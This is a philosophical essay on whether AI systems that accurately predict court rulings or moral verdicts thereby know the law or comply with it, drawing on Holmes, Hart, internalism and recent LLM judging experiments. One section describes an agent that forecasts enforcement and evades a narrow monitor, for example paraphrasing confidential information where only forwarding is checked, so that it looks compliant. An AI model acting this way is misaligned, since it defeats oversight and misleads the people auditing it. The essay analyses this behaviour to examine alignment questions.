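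Competent people also often can't give good reasons for their judgments. Native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks, and Chomsky called this unspoken knowledge competence. A tactful person may know what not to say at a funeral without being able to explain why. Poor explanations are therefore weak evidence of incompetence, in people or machines. Good explanations are also weaker evidence of competence in a language model than in a person, because language models easily produce fluent justifications. The tests that change relevant and irrelevant facts avoid both problems because they don't depend on how well the system explains its judgments.

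People don't do perfectly on those tests either. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower and more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls. It would be unfair to call a model incompetent for a weakness that most people share, but the size of the effect matters. A judge who changed more than a fifth of their verdicts when they had to explain them first would not be fit for the job.

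*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes setting requirements for the structure of a system's judgments before anyone decides which values it should have. This is one way to avoid comparing the system with people. It would also help with differences in norms between cultures, which Haas and colleagues think may require a global effort to develop local tests. But structure can't be enough by itself, since a person can apply a cruel rule with perfect consistency.

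Low accuracy can understate competence too. Suppose a court applies its own rules correctly in 80 cases out of 100 and misapplies them in the other 20, reaching the opposite result each time. A system that always worked out what the rules require would predict only 80 per cent of the court's decisions correctly. A system that had also learned the court's recurring errors could score higher without knowing the law any better.

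Raina and colleagues similarly say that a wrong prediction can come from real ambiguity in a case or from missing context, which they give as a reason to value legal reasoning above accuracy. This explanation needs independent evidence each time it is offered, because otherwise any failed forecast could be blamed on the judges. If specialists read the case without knowing the ruling and agree with the system's prediction, for example, the court may well have been erratic.

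## Predicting a decision versus making one

Calling a ruling mistaken assumes that the law can differ from what the court decides. Oliver Wendell Holmes, an American judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, seemed to deny this in *The Path of the Law* (1897), an address on the study of law. He defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". If he was right, a program that predicted every ruling would capture all of the law, and accuracy in predicting rulings would directly measure legal knowledge.

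### Holmes and the bad man

Holmes told his audience to look at the law as a bad man would. The bad man has no interest in conscience, but he wants to stay out of jail and keep his money. To him, a fine is no different from a tax of the same amount, and a duty to keep a contract means only that he will have to pay damages if he breaks it. Lawyers similarly leave out the fact that a client wore a white hat when he made a contract, because the hat won't affect what the court does.

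The prediction theory of law can be set out as an argument:

1. People consult the law to find out when courts will use the power of the state against them.
2. Statutes, past cases and textbooks matter only as evidence of what courts will do.
3. Calling an act a breach of duty adds nothing to a forecast of what will happen to the person who does it.
4. The law therefore consists of predictions of what courts will do.

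The first premise is true of many people who hire lawyers, but the conclusion also depends on the second and third, which are much harder to defend. Under this conclusion, the law is only what we can predict, so, as Stiglitz points out, it has less meaning when our predictions are poor. Oddly, a better forecasting program would then give the law more content even if no judge or legislator had done anything.

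### Hart's objections

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked the prediction theory of law in *The Concept of Law* (1961), partly in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*. One of his objections is that a judge who asks what the law requires isn't forecasting their own ruling. A judge who knows that they usually side with the police has good evidence of how they will rule, but that evidence doesn't help them decide how they should rule.

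Hart compares a court to the scorer in a game. Players without an official scorer keep count by applying the scoring rule. If they appoint a scorer whose word is final, the scorer applies the same rule. A player who calls out the score is also applying the rule, not predicting what the scorer will say. The only difference is that the scorer's count is official.

The comparison also shows how a final decision can be mistaken. A drunk or dishonest scorer might record a run when the batsman never moved. The run counts, but the scorer has broken the rule. Similarly, a supreme court's ruling is binding even if the court has misread the law. Hart imagines a different game, "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. The scorer in that game can't make a mistake, and the players can only predict what the scorer will say.

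Hart also objects that people use rules as grounds for criticism. They cite the law to justify demands, blame others and admit fault, and people don't use "you will probably be fined" for these purposes. Someone who has bribed the court still has a legal duty, although the court will certainly not punish them. If a duty were only a prediction of punishment, it would be contradictory to say that they had one.

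Finally, the theory can't explain what a court is. A judge's ruling differs from a passer-by's opinion because rules give the judge authority to decide. Those rules can't be predictions of what courts will do, since without them there would be no courts to predict.

Hart does leave some room for prediction. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it may not settle whether a child can drive an electric toy car there. Hart calls this feature of general rules their open texture. When a rule doesn't settle a case, people can only predict which way a court will choose. The US Supreme Court hears many such cases, so the prediction theory looks more plausible there than in a traffic court. But a rule can leave some cases unsettled and still bind people in all the others.

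### Accepting a rule and stating what it requires

The bad man may obey every law, so obedience alone doesn't separate him from people who treat the law as a standard. Hart called their attitude the internal point of view. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), explains it as accepting a rule as a guide to conduct. People who accept a rule intend to follow it, criticise those who break it, treat such criticism as legitimate, and use words like "ought" and "wrong". They needn't think the rule is morally good, since a judge, for example, can accept the law just to earn a salary.

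People can follow a rule without thinking about it each time. Hart contrasts an experienced chess player, who moves a piece without reflecting, with a baby who happens to push the piece to the right square. The player is following the rules because they would cite them if challenged. So a program that doesn't consult a rule step by step may still be applying it. To tell whether it is, one also has to see how it responds to challenges and mistakes.

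Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who studied under Hart, drew attention to detached statements, which neither express acceptance of a norm nor predict anyone's behaviour. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he gives the example of telling a vegetarian friend, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." The speaker, who may eat meat every day, is saying what vegetarianism requires, not predicting that the friend will refuse the dish. Lawyers make many detached statements when they advise on laws they dislike.

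Statements about taking off one's hat in church show how these uses differ.

| Statement | Use | What would make it mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| "It was wrong of me to keep my hat on" | Internal, from someone who accepts the rule | The rule allowed the hat |
| "You should take your hat off here", from a guide who isn't religious | Detached | The rule allowed the hat |
| "The members accept a rule against hats" | External description | They accept no such rule |
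| "They will ask you to leave" | Prediction | Nobody asks |

A program's output of "violation" could be a detached statement about the European Convention on Human Rights or a prediction of the Court's decision. Researchers who score the output against verdict labels treat it as a prediction, because they count it as wrong whenever it differs from the Court's verdict. Detached statements also show why normative competence doesn't require the internal point of view, since a person or a program can work out what a norm requires without accepting it.

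### Was Holmes talking about judges?

Defenders of Holmes reply that he was describing what a client wants to know, not what a judge has to do. The text supports them well. Holmes begins with the reasons people pay lawyers, calls predicting what courts will do a business, and asks his audience to imagine only "for the moment" that they are indifferent to greater things. When he turns to judges, he describes an often unconscious judgment about the relative worth of competing policies, which lies behind the logic of their opinions and is quite different from prediction.

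In *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, Luban (1997) also connects Holmes's theory of law with his ideas about legal practice. Luban warns against reading later realists' views into Holmes's essay, and thinks Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his conclusions.

On this reading, Holmes and Hart agree about judges. But the reply can't justify Holmes's statement that a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction", because that is a claim about what duties are, not only about what clients care about. The reply also leaves out the puzzled client, who is willing to do what the law requires and wants to be told what that is. Hart thought this client was just as important as the bad man. *Seeing Tort Law from the Internal Point of View* (2006) observes that many people credit Hart with refuting Holmes's account of duty, but that Holmes's ideas still dominate academic work on tort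 law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

### A perfect predictor as the court

Suppose a program has predicted every Strasbourg ruling correctly for ten years, and the member states then dismiss the judges and make its outputs binding. If its task is still to predict what the court will decide, it can no longer be wrong, because whatever it outputs is the court's decision. Either "violation" or "no violation" would be 100 per cent accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one.

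The states could ask the program to predict what the former judges would have decided. That question is meaningful, but nobody can check the answers once the judges have gone. The states could instead ask what the Convention requires. The program would then be doing a judge's job, and its perfect record would be evidence that it could do that job only to the extent that the former judges had read the Convention correctly.

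Retraining the program on its own rulings would make matters worse. Suppose a less perfect program is given 100 similar cases, in which the former judges would have found 70 violations. The program can't tell which 70, so its best forecast is "violation" in every case, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Once it replaces the judges, the same policy leads it to find a violation in all 100 cases, and governments lose the 30 they should have won, if the former judges were right. When the program is retrained on those rulings, it learns that such cases always end in a finding of violation. Its measured accuracy rises from 70 to 100 per cent and its confidence rises too, although it has learned nothing about the Convention.

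Human courts can also entrench their mistakes by following their own precedents. But judges can later recognize that a precedent was wrong, while a program that learns only from verdict labels can't distinguish a mistaken ruling from a correct one.

### A language model decides an appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested whether a language model decides cases as judges do. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges and, in a second study, to 91 students. The appeal was based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military chief of aiding war crimes by supplying the army that committed them. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help at the crimes.

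Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Each participant saw one of two real, nonbinding precedents from the tribunal. One held that proof of specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and the other held that it was necessary, which supported a reversal. The defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or one who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. This difference had no bearing on the legal question.

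Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. The percentages below follow from the differences they report between groups.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges who upheld the conviction | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
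| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 93 per cent of the time and the sympathetic defendant's 56 per cent of the time. The precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. GPT-4o was 22 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent supported it, but how sympathetic the defendant was made no significant difference. Posner and Saran conclude that the model is a competent but formalistic judge that behaves more like the students than the judges.

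Calling GPT-4o "competent" is generous, because it upheld the conviction about three times out of four even when the precedent supported reversal, more often than the students did. The contrast with the judges also comes mostly from the first row of the table, which covers only ten judges, four of whom upheld the conviction. In addition, 100 runs of one model can't be treated as decisions by 100 separate judges.

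None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Hart accepted that a judge may decide on a hunch and then pick a rule that fits, although he thought most decisions weren't made this way. The experiment suggests that judges' opinions can leave out something that influenced them, so a program trained on those opinions might never learn about it.

### The same model as judge and forecaster

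Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o the same materials and asked it to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction, instead of deciding the case itself. It answered 18 for three of the combinations and 17 for the fourth, an average of 71 per cent. Of the 31 real judges, 23 (74 per cent) upheld it. The model therefore estimated the overall rate well but didn't predict which combinations the judges would treat differently. Its predictions differed from the judges' rates by an average of 23 percentage points across the four combinations, slightly more than the 21 points when it decided the case itself.

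In another test, the model read a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges with different philosophies disagree about a murder case. It predicted that two of them would uphold the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when Posner and Saran told it to decide the appeal itself, applying each judge's philosophy, it followed precedent and upheld the conviction every time, even under the two philosophies that it had predicted would lead to a reversal.

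Telling GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, as real judges do, didn't produce a sympathy effect either. The model generated replies explaining that the defendant's later good works didn't reduce his guilt.

### Why stricter judging can mean worse forecasts

The judges' votes show what a forecaster would lose by following precedent. The table applies four simple rules to the 31 votes.

| Rule for predicting a vote | Votes predicted correctly |
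|---|---|
| Always uphold the conviction | 23 (74%) |
| Do what the precedent supports | 13 (42%) |
| Uphold only if the defendant is unsympathetic | 21 (68%) |
| Reverse only if the defendant is sympathetic and the precedent supports conviction | 25 (81%) |

The rule that follows the law most closely predicts the votes least accurately. The last rule predicts them best, partly because it was chosen with the votes already known. But no lawyer could defend it, because under it judges would spare the sympathetic defendant only when the precedent is against him. When judges depart from doctrine in a consistent way, a predictor has to copy those departures to score well.

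A system that always did what the precedent supported would differ from the judges' rates by about 58 points on average. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the most recent model Posner and Saran tested, differed by 58 to 60 points, so it must have followed the precedent almost without exception. It followed precedent much more strictly than GPT-4o did and matched the human judges much less closely. In 12 of 14 repetitions with other models or settings, the model was closer to the students than to the judges. The main exception was GPT-4.1. Some of the newer models responded to sympathy, perhaps because they could read the full documents, whereas GPT-4o worked from summaries of the longest ones.

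Posner and Saran report similar results from a follow-up study of a car accident case about which state's law applied. Neither law nor sympathy influenced the 61 human judges, while the language models mostly responded to the law and not to sympathy.

Posner and Saran think that this doesn't make the models better judges, because by that standard students would also be better judges than professionals. But students could be better at ignoring an irrelevant fact and worse at everything else a judge does, such as deciding which witness to believe. A more persuasive argument is that judges sometimes need to depart from a rule to avoid a terrible result, which a strict system wouldn't do. However, nothing in this experiment suggests that the judges were avoiding a terrible result when they were harder on the man who had been rude about the tribunal.

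Some laws make prediction part of a judge's task. Posner and Saran discuss bail in New York, where the law requires judges to consider only whether the defendant is likely to flee. In a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm predicted flight much better than the judges did, partly because many judges also considered how serious the crime was. A program that predicted the judges' decisions, rather than the defendants' behavior, would have learned to factor in the seriousness of the crime as well.

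### How easily argument sways a model

A judge has to listen to both sides, and a hearing is pointless if nothing said in it could change the judge's mind. But a judge who always sides with the more skilful lawyer isn't deciding cases on their merits. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured where language models fall between these extremes.

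Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They had four language models act as advocates and write arguments for both sides of each case. They then gave 20 models or model settings the facts and one argument for each side, always by different advocates, and asked who should win. Each advocate's side was chosen at random, so if argument quality made no difference, each would win about half the time.

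The stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on which model was judging. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent. A better argument ought to win more often, so these figures don't show that the models were too easily swayed. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that legal content mattered, since advocates did slightly better when they had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. The win rates cover only model judges, so they don't show whether a good lawyer would sway a human judge less.

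However, swapping the order of the two sides' arguments changed the winner in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, and order can't be a good reason for a ruling. The highest rate was for GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting, which had seemed the hardest model to persuade. It was probably failing to tell strong arguments from weak ones, rather than holding firm to its own view of the law. The larger commercial models were much steadier, at 11 to 18 per cent.

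If a court tends to favour whoever speaks last, or whoever hires a famous lawyer, a good forecast has to take that into account, even though a judge would be wrong to give either fact any weight.

### Guidance and reliance on forecasts

Predictability matters even if one rejects the prediction theory. Legal philosophers as different as Hart, Raz and Fuller agree that law should guide people's conduct, and Stiglitz argues that it can do this only if people can foresee how courts will apply it. A company that knows it would be liable for a dangerous product can make the product safer. Two parties who expect the same ruling can settle and save the cost of a trial. Models like Stiglitz's now correctly predict about four in five Supreme Court outcomes, and he expects lawyers to rely increasingly on forecasts.

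A forecast alone gives less guidance than a rule. Suppose a program predicts that a factory owner has an 80 per cent chance of losing a lawsuit. The forecast gives the owner a reason to settle, but doesn't show whether to install a guard rail, train the staff or replace the machine. A court's opinion gives reasons, so the owner can learn from it which of these the law requires.

Stiglitz worries that if parties rely heavily on forecasts and settle every case with a predictable result, courts will publish fewer opinions explaining the law. He cites research showing that state courts now decide fewer disputes about online consumer contracts, which has left that area of law less developed. The people most likely to give up would be those whose cases could change the law, because a program trained on past rulings will usually predict that they will lose. His example is *Brown v. Board of Education*,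 the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. Even Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, doubted that the justices were ready for it, and a model trained on earlier rulings would probably have predicted defeat.

Marshall went ahead anyway, so poor odds don't stop every important case. Stiglitz accepts this and claims only that reliance on forecasts would slow legal change. Most change comes from small cases in which a court recognises an exception to an earlier ruling, and few people would bring one for the sake of principle. He concludes that a legal system needs some predictability, but not as much as possible. Hart had similarly concluded that people need rules they can apply for themselves, but that courts also need to leave some questions open until a real case shows what is at stake.

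Forecasts may also influence the judges. Chief Justice John Roberts said in March 2026 that it might take "a great deal of courage" to rule against a confident algorithm. If judges deferred to forecasts, that alone would make the forecasts more accurate, and later programs would be trained on rulings that earlier forecasts had influenced.

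## Why accurate prediction does not imply compliance

Anyone who can predict a verdict, including a judge who sees a confident forecast, still has to decide whether to follow it. A smuggler may correctly predict which goods a court would treat as contraband and use that prediction to decide what to hide from a customs officer, who has made the same prediction to decide what to stop.

Most of the systems described so far only output verdicts, so they have almost no conduct to assess. A program that classifies judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, for example, does not detain anyone or open prisoners' letters. Compliance becomes an issue when a predictor is part of something that acts, such as a person or a program that sends messages and spends money for its users.

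### The argument

The argument that accuracy doesn't settle compliance has six steps:

1. A predictor maps situations to verdicts. Given an act and its circumstances, it returns a label such as "allowed" or "forbidden".
2. A policy maps situations to actions. Given the circumstances, it selects what the agent does.
3. Accuracy depends only on how the predictor's labels compare with the recorded ones.
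4. Compliance depends on which actions the policy selects.
5. The same predictor can serve a policy that selects acts labelled "allowed", a policy that selects acts labelled "forbidden", or a policy that ignores the labels.
6. The accuracy of an agent's predictor therefore doesn't determine whether the agent complies.

Accurate prediction does not imply compliance, mainly because the same predictor can serve opposite policies. Suppose the last line of a simple program picks an act with the predicted label "allowed", and a programmer changes that word to "forbidden". The predictions and their accuracy stay the same, but the program now picks the acts it used to avoid.

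People can also know a norm and leave it out of their decisions. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even knowing what is really good or right does not settle whether to consult those facts when deciding what to do.

The argument resembles a broader claim about artificial agents, which Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version. The argument about prediction assumes much less than either, because it concerns a single skill. Someone who thinks a superintelligent machine would discover what is good and pursue it can still accept that a program for predicting Strasbourg rulings could be useful to a government that wants to violate the Convention.

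### A worked model

Suppose an agent chooses from 200 acts. A norm allows 100 of them and forbids the other 100. A predictor labels 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It therefore labels 95 allowed acts and 5 forbidden ones "allowed", and 95 forbidden acts and 5 allowed ones "forbidden". The table shows how often three agents with this predictor comply if each picks at random from the acts it considers.

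| Acts the agent considers | Really allowed | Really forbidden | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those labelled "allowed" | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| Those labelled "forbidden" | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| All of them, ignoring the labels | 100 | 100 | 50% |

All three agents would get the same score on a test of verdict prediction.

Agents can also mix these approaches. Let *a* be the predictor's accuracy and *q* the share of the agent's choices that come from acts labelled "allowed", with the rest coming from acts labelled "forbidden". Then:

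compliance = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)

At 50 per cent accuracy, the labels are useless and every agent complies half the time, whatever its *q*. At 75 per cent accuracy, compliance can be anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent, and at perfect accuracy, anywhere from 0 to 100. A better predictor widens the range of possible compliance, but *q* determines where in that range an agent falls. An agent with a *q* of 0.2 mostly picks acts labelled "forbidden", so raising the accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent lowers its compliance from 35 to 23 per cent.

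In the model, a norm forbids half of what an agent could do, but most norms forbid far less. If only 10 per cent of the acts are forbidden and the predictor is as good as before, an agent that follows the predictor's labels complies 99 per cent of the time, one that ignores them complies 90 per cent of the time, and one that seeks out acts labelled "forbidden" complies 32 per cent of the time. Compliance rates therefore need a baseline, just as accuracy does, because an agent that complies 90 per cent of the time may be paying no attention to the norm.

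### Forecasting enforcement

Few agents seek out forbidden acts for their own sake. Far more are like Holmes's bad man, who cares only about what will happen to him and so needs to predict punishments rather than verdicts.

Suppose an agent would gain more from any of 100 forbidden acts than from any allowed one, and the authorities punish 60 of the 100. The agent's forecast of punishment is correct for 95 per cent of the punished acts and 95 per cent of the unpunished ones, so it labels 38 of the 40 unpunished acts "safe", along with 3 of the 60 punished ones. If the agent picks only from these 41 acts, it gets punished about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for an agent that picks forbidden acts at random. Neither agent ever complies, but an observer who saw only the penalties might conclude that the forecasting agent obeys the rules about 93 per cent of the time.

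The same forecast could help an inspector find the places where enforcement is failing, so it doesn't fix its own use either.

An agent that treats a norm only as a cost would behave exactly like one that accepts the norm if the authorities punished every violation heavily enough. The two would differ only when enforcement lapsed. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that the first agent complies "because, and only so long as, complying is the option that pays". Its example is a norm against disclosing information in any form, which covers forwarding, quoting, paraphrasing and attaching it, as well as methods nobody has thought of yet. If the people checking look only for forwarded messages, an agent that forecasts enforcement can paraphrase instead. An agent that accepts the norm would not, because paraphrasing also discloses the information.

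### Entailment and evidence

The statement that accuracy implies nothing about compliance could mean that an agent can predict accurately without complying, which the worked model proves. It could also mean that accuracy is no evidence of compliance, which is a stronger claim and often false.

A high score on a test of verdict prediction is evidence that an agent is a complier only if compliers are more likely than non-compliers to get one. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that an agent is a complier, and the agent then scores high. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability that it is a complier is the chance that a complier would score high, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance that a non-complier would.

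| Chance that a complier scores well | Chance that a non-complier scores well | Probability of compliance after a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 46% |

The 61 per cent figure might fit table manners. People who want to behave well at dinner make an effort to learn what others expect, while people who don't care often never find out, so knowing the rules is a modest sign of following them. If tax evaders study the rules more closely than ordinary taxpayers do, tax law might fit the 46 per cent figure, and a high score would be slight evidence of evasion.

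A program trained directly on verdict labels is closer to the case where the estimate of compliance stays at 50 per cent, because the training produces a high score whatever the program is later used for. The same score can therefore be weaker evidence of compliance for a machine than for a person, who usually learns norms while living under them.

The starting odds matter too. If only one agent in ten is a complier, likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.60 raise the probability that an agent is a complier from 10 to only 15 per cent. All these figures are invented, and real ones would have to come from experiments that measure both what agents know and what they do.

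### Why low accuracy counts against compliance

In the worked model, an agent whose predictor is 60 per cent accurate can't comply more than 60 per cent of the time. An agent that depends on its predictions can therefore comply reliably only if they are good, so few reliable compliers will score badly. Suppose the chance of a high score is 0.95 for compliers and 0.60 for non-compliers, which makes the chance of a low score 0.05 and 0.40 respectively. Starting from even odds, a low score would cut the probability of compliance to 11 per cent, while a high score would raise it only to 61 per cent. A low score is therefore much stronger evidence of non-compliance than a high score is of compliance.

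Some recent agents do seem to break norms because they don't know them. In *NormGym* (2026), a model joins a simulated community and has to complete tasks while working out an unstated norm. GPT-5.6 Sol did both successfully 44.0 per cent of the time. When told the norm, it succeeded 90.7 per cent of the time, so ignorance of the norm explains most of its failures. *Reading the Room* (Liu and Nalisnick, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a simulated debate where invented norms controlled who could take part. The basic agents failed to learn the norms, even though knowing them would have made their answers more accurate.

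The limit applies only to agents that depend on their own predictions. Someone who never gambles complies with every gambling law without knowing any of them. A new employee can comply by asking before acting or by copying a careful colleague. A low score for predicting a court is also weaker evidence about compliance if the court often misapplies its own rules.

### Motivational internalism

Many philosophers think that moral judgment and action are more closely connected than this argument suggests. Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act wrong necessarily brings some motivation not to do it. Bromwich's *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* describes a friend who can't decide whether to vote. Just before the polls close, you convince him that he morally ought to. He thanks you for settling the matter and goes home to bed, saying he doesn't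 see why this gives him any motive to vote. Most people would be baffled, and might doubt that he had really accepted that he ought to vote.

Internalism also explains why people's conduct tends to change with their moral views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes Michael Smith's argument about a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic. If someone persuades her that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. Smith thinks the best explanation is that moral judgments motivate people by their nature. If he is right, a system that makes accurate moral judgments might have to be motivated to act on them.

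Externalists, who deny any necessary connection between moral judgment and motivation, point to the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgments but doesn't care about them. They explain the protester's change of heart by a separate desire to do what is right, which most people have but a person could lack. Bromwich discusses a more extreme example from Richard Joyce. Eugenie has a good upbringing and a sensitive moral sense until two libertines corrupt her. She still calls charity good and debauchery wicked, but she is now repelled by what she calls good and drawn to what she calls wicked. She corresponds to the agent in the worked model who chooses from the acts labelled "forbidden". Many philosophers find such a person hard to believe in, but someone who is merely indifferent is easier to imagine.

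The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that amoralists don't make real moral judgments but use words like "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense. *Logic Fact and representation* quotes a passage from *The Language of Morals* in which Hare says that "You ought to go and call on the So-and-sos" can mean merely that a visit would conform to a standard that other people accept. A criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence may likewise tell the judge that what he did was "wrong", meaning only that others think so.

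This reply defends internalism, but it also means internalism is no objection to the argument about prediction. If a program's "it's wrong" only forecasts what a crowd would condemn, it is at most an inverted-commas judgment. Forecasting other people's verdicts isn't making a moral judgment of one's own, so internalism doesn't imply that the forecaster has any motive to comply.

In *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, a defence of internalism, Lenman (1999) explains why not everyone could use "good" to mean only "what other people consider good". The word would then mean what other people consider other people to consider good, and so on without end, so somebody has to make moral judgments in the ordinary sense. Similarly, if every program only forecast the other programs' verdicts, there would be no verdicts to forecast.

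Lenman also imagines a planet called Amorality, where scientists skillfully detect and record moral facts but take no practical interest in them. He thinks the story is preposterous, and that externalists can't explain why. The story sounds much less strange if the scientists are studying which acts people on Earth condemn. An anthropologist could do that without sharing any of their attitudes, and a verdict predictor does roughly the same thing.

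### If the judgments were genuine

An internalist who replies that some systems make moral judgments of their own, as well as forecasts, can't use accuracy to establish this by internalist standards. Bromwich points out that externalists credit the amoralist with understanding because the amoralist applies words like "right" to the correct acts. Internalists can agree that the amoralist does this and still deny that it is enough for understanding or genuine judgment.

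She supports the distinction with an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. A man she calls Albert can pick out sofas as well as anyone, but he believes they are works of art or religious objects and that most would collapse if anyone sat on them. He applies the word correctly without understanding what a sofa is. A longer test would probably expose Albert, since he would say odd things about how to furnish a living room. It might not expose an amoralist, who could say all the usual things about morality and differ from other people only in behavior.

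Even a genuine judgment would not guarantee compliance. In *The Refined Moral Problem* (2023), Smith repeats his claim that someone who judges an act right is motivated to do it "ceteris paribus", or other things being equal. Depression or weakness of will can remove the motive, and a stronger desire can outweigh it. A person may be reluctant to lie and still lie whenever there is enough money in it.

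According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare held the stronger view that sincerely agreeing that one ought to do something involves an overriding desire to do it. People who agree but don't even try must then be psychologically unable to, or be using "ought" in a weaker sense. This ties judgment closely to action, but it makes a good verdict less useful as evidence of what someone will do, because an observer first has to look at what that person does to find out whether their "ought" is sincere.

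Other internalists have weakened the view to deal with awkward cases. Suppose a woman spends twenty years helping the sick and poor because she thinks she ought to. She then decides she has done enough and loses all motivation, but she still thinks she ought to help. Some philosophers say her judgment is still moral because it once moved her. Others say a belief counts as moral if beliefs of that kind move people in the believer's community. Under this communal version, a program's outputs might even count as moral beliefs, because the people around it act on such beliefs. But this does not imply that the program would act on them, because the communal version only requires that such beliefs move people in the community.

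Brain injuries provide a disputed real example. The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, an area at the front of the brain, reason normally about morality and make the same moral claims as other people, but don't reliably act on them. They also lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged stimuli, which she takes as a sign that they lack motivation. Critics reply that the patients lack moral concepts, that they only report what other people consider right or wrong, or that they do have some motivation. Most of these objections concern whether the patients' verdicts count as moral judgments, not whether they match other people's. If they do match, the patients show that someone can give the right verdicts without reliably acting on them.

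### Understanding that includes being moved

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell connects knowledge and conduct more closely. He describes a kind person as someone who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason alone. Someone who also needed the prospect of a good reputation to act wouldn't be showing kindness. McDowell concludes that virtue is a kind of knowledge, similar to perception.

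McDowell rejects the obvious objection that a person could see exactly what the kind person sees and do nothing. Following Aristotle, he says that a desire to do something else clouds such a person's appreciation of the situation. On his view, the situation silences a virtuous person's reasons for acting badly rather than outweighing them, so they no longer count as reasons. If two people return a lost wallet, one after a struggle with temptation and the other without ever considering the money a reason to keep it, only the second fully sees what the situation requires.

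If McDowell is right, anyone who fully understands a norm will follow it. But a person who struggles over whether to return a wallet would still answer "return it" on any test of verdicts, and so would a thief who knows what honest people think. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't imply compliance, even on McDowell's view. He would say that someone who gives the correct verdict but doesn't act on it lacks full understanding, whereas externalists hold that a person can fully understand a norm and still break it.

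McDowell also uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein that applies to any test score. Someone told to keep adding 2 correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008. The numbers up to 1,000 were consistent both with understanding the instruction and with continuing this way. McDowell uses the example to attack the idea that understanding a rule is a hidden mechanism that produces correct answers, but it also shows that no finite list of correct verdicts, or of good deeds, can guarantee the next one.

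Followers of David Hume reject McDowell's account because they think knowledge alone can't move anyone to act. In their view, a belief is meant to fit the world, and acting also requires a desire to change it. In *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, Sinhababu (2016) replies to McDowell with an account that ties virtue closely to desire. If the Humeans are right, even complete knowledge of a norm would not make a predictor comply unless it also had a desire to.

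Some writers avoid the dispute by including conduct in their definitions. *Artificial Persons* (2026) defines normative competence as the capacity to form one's judgments and constrain one's actions in light of moral norms. Under that definition competence does imply compliance, but a test of verdicts measures only the capacity to form judgments. *Artificial Persons* bases its claim that leading language models already have considerable competence partly on their ability to govern their behaviour by long documents of principles.

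*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a classification of language models' abilities, lists moral judgment, moral motivation and moral implementation as different skills. Judgment means giving a situation the right moral label, motivation means standing by one's stated principles, and implementation means carrying out a decision despite fear, risk or opposition. A system could do well on the first and badly on the others, so it is more useful to measure them separately.

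### Training that shapes conduct

A more practical objection is that developers rarely attach a predictor to a separate policy. In a language model, one network produces both the verdicts and the actions, so a programmer can't simply change the word "allowed" to "forbidden" in the policy. Training the network on norms may also change its behavior as well as its predictions.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) provides some evidence that training carries over in this way. Researchers trained each model on reactions that reflected a belief about itself, such as being worthless, and then gave it unrelated tasks. In four sets of results, models trained to believe they were worthless were 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than models trained to believe they were worthy. Training on other pairs of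 opposite beliefs made a difference of only 3.9 to 7.9 points.

The effect was selective, however. Models refused between 94 and 100 per cent of harmful requests whichever belief the researchers had instilled, and beliefs about being lovable had no clear effect on behaviour. The experiment also concerned models' beliefs about themselves rather than about norms. It shows that training on one kind of text can change how a model behaves in other contexts, but it does not show that training on verdicts makes a model comply with them.

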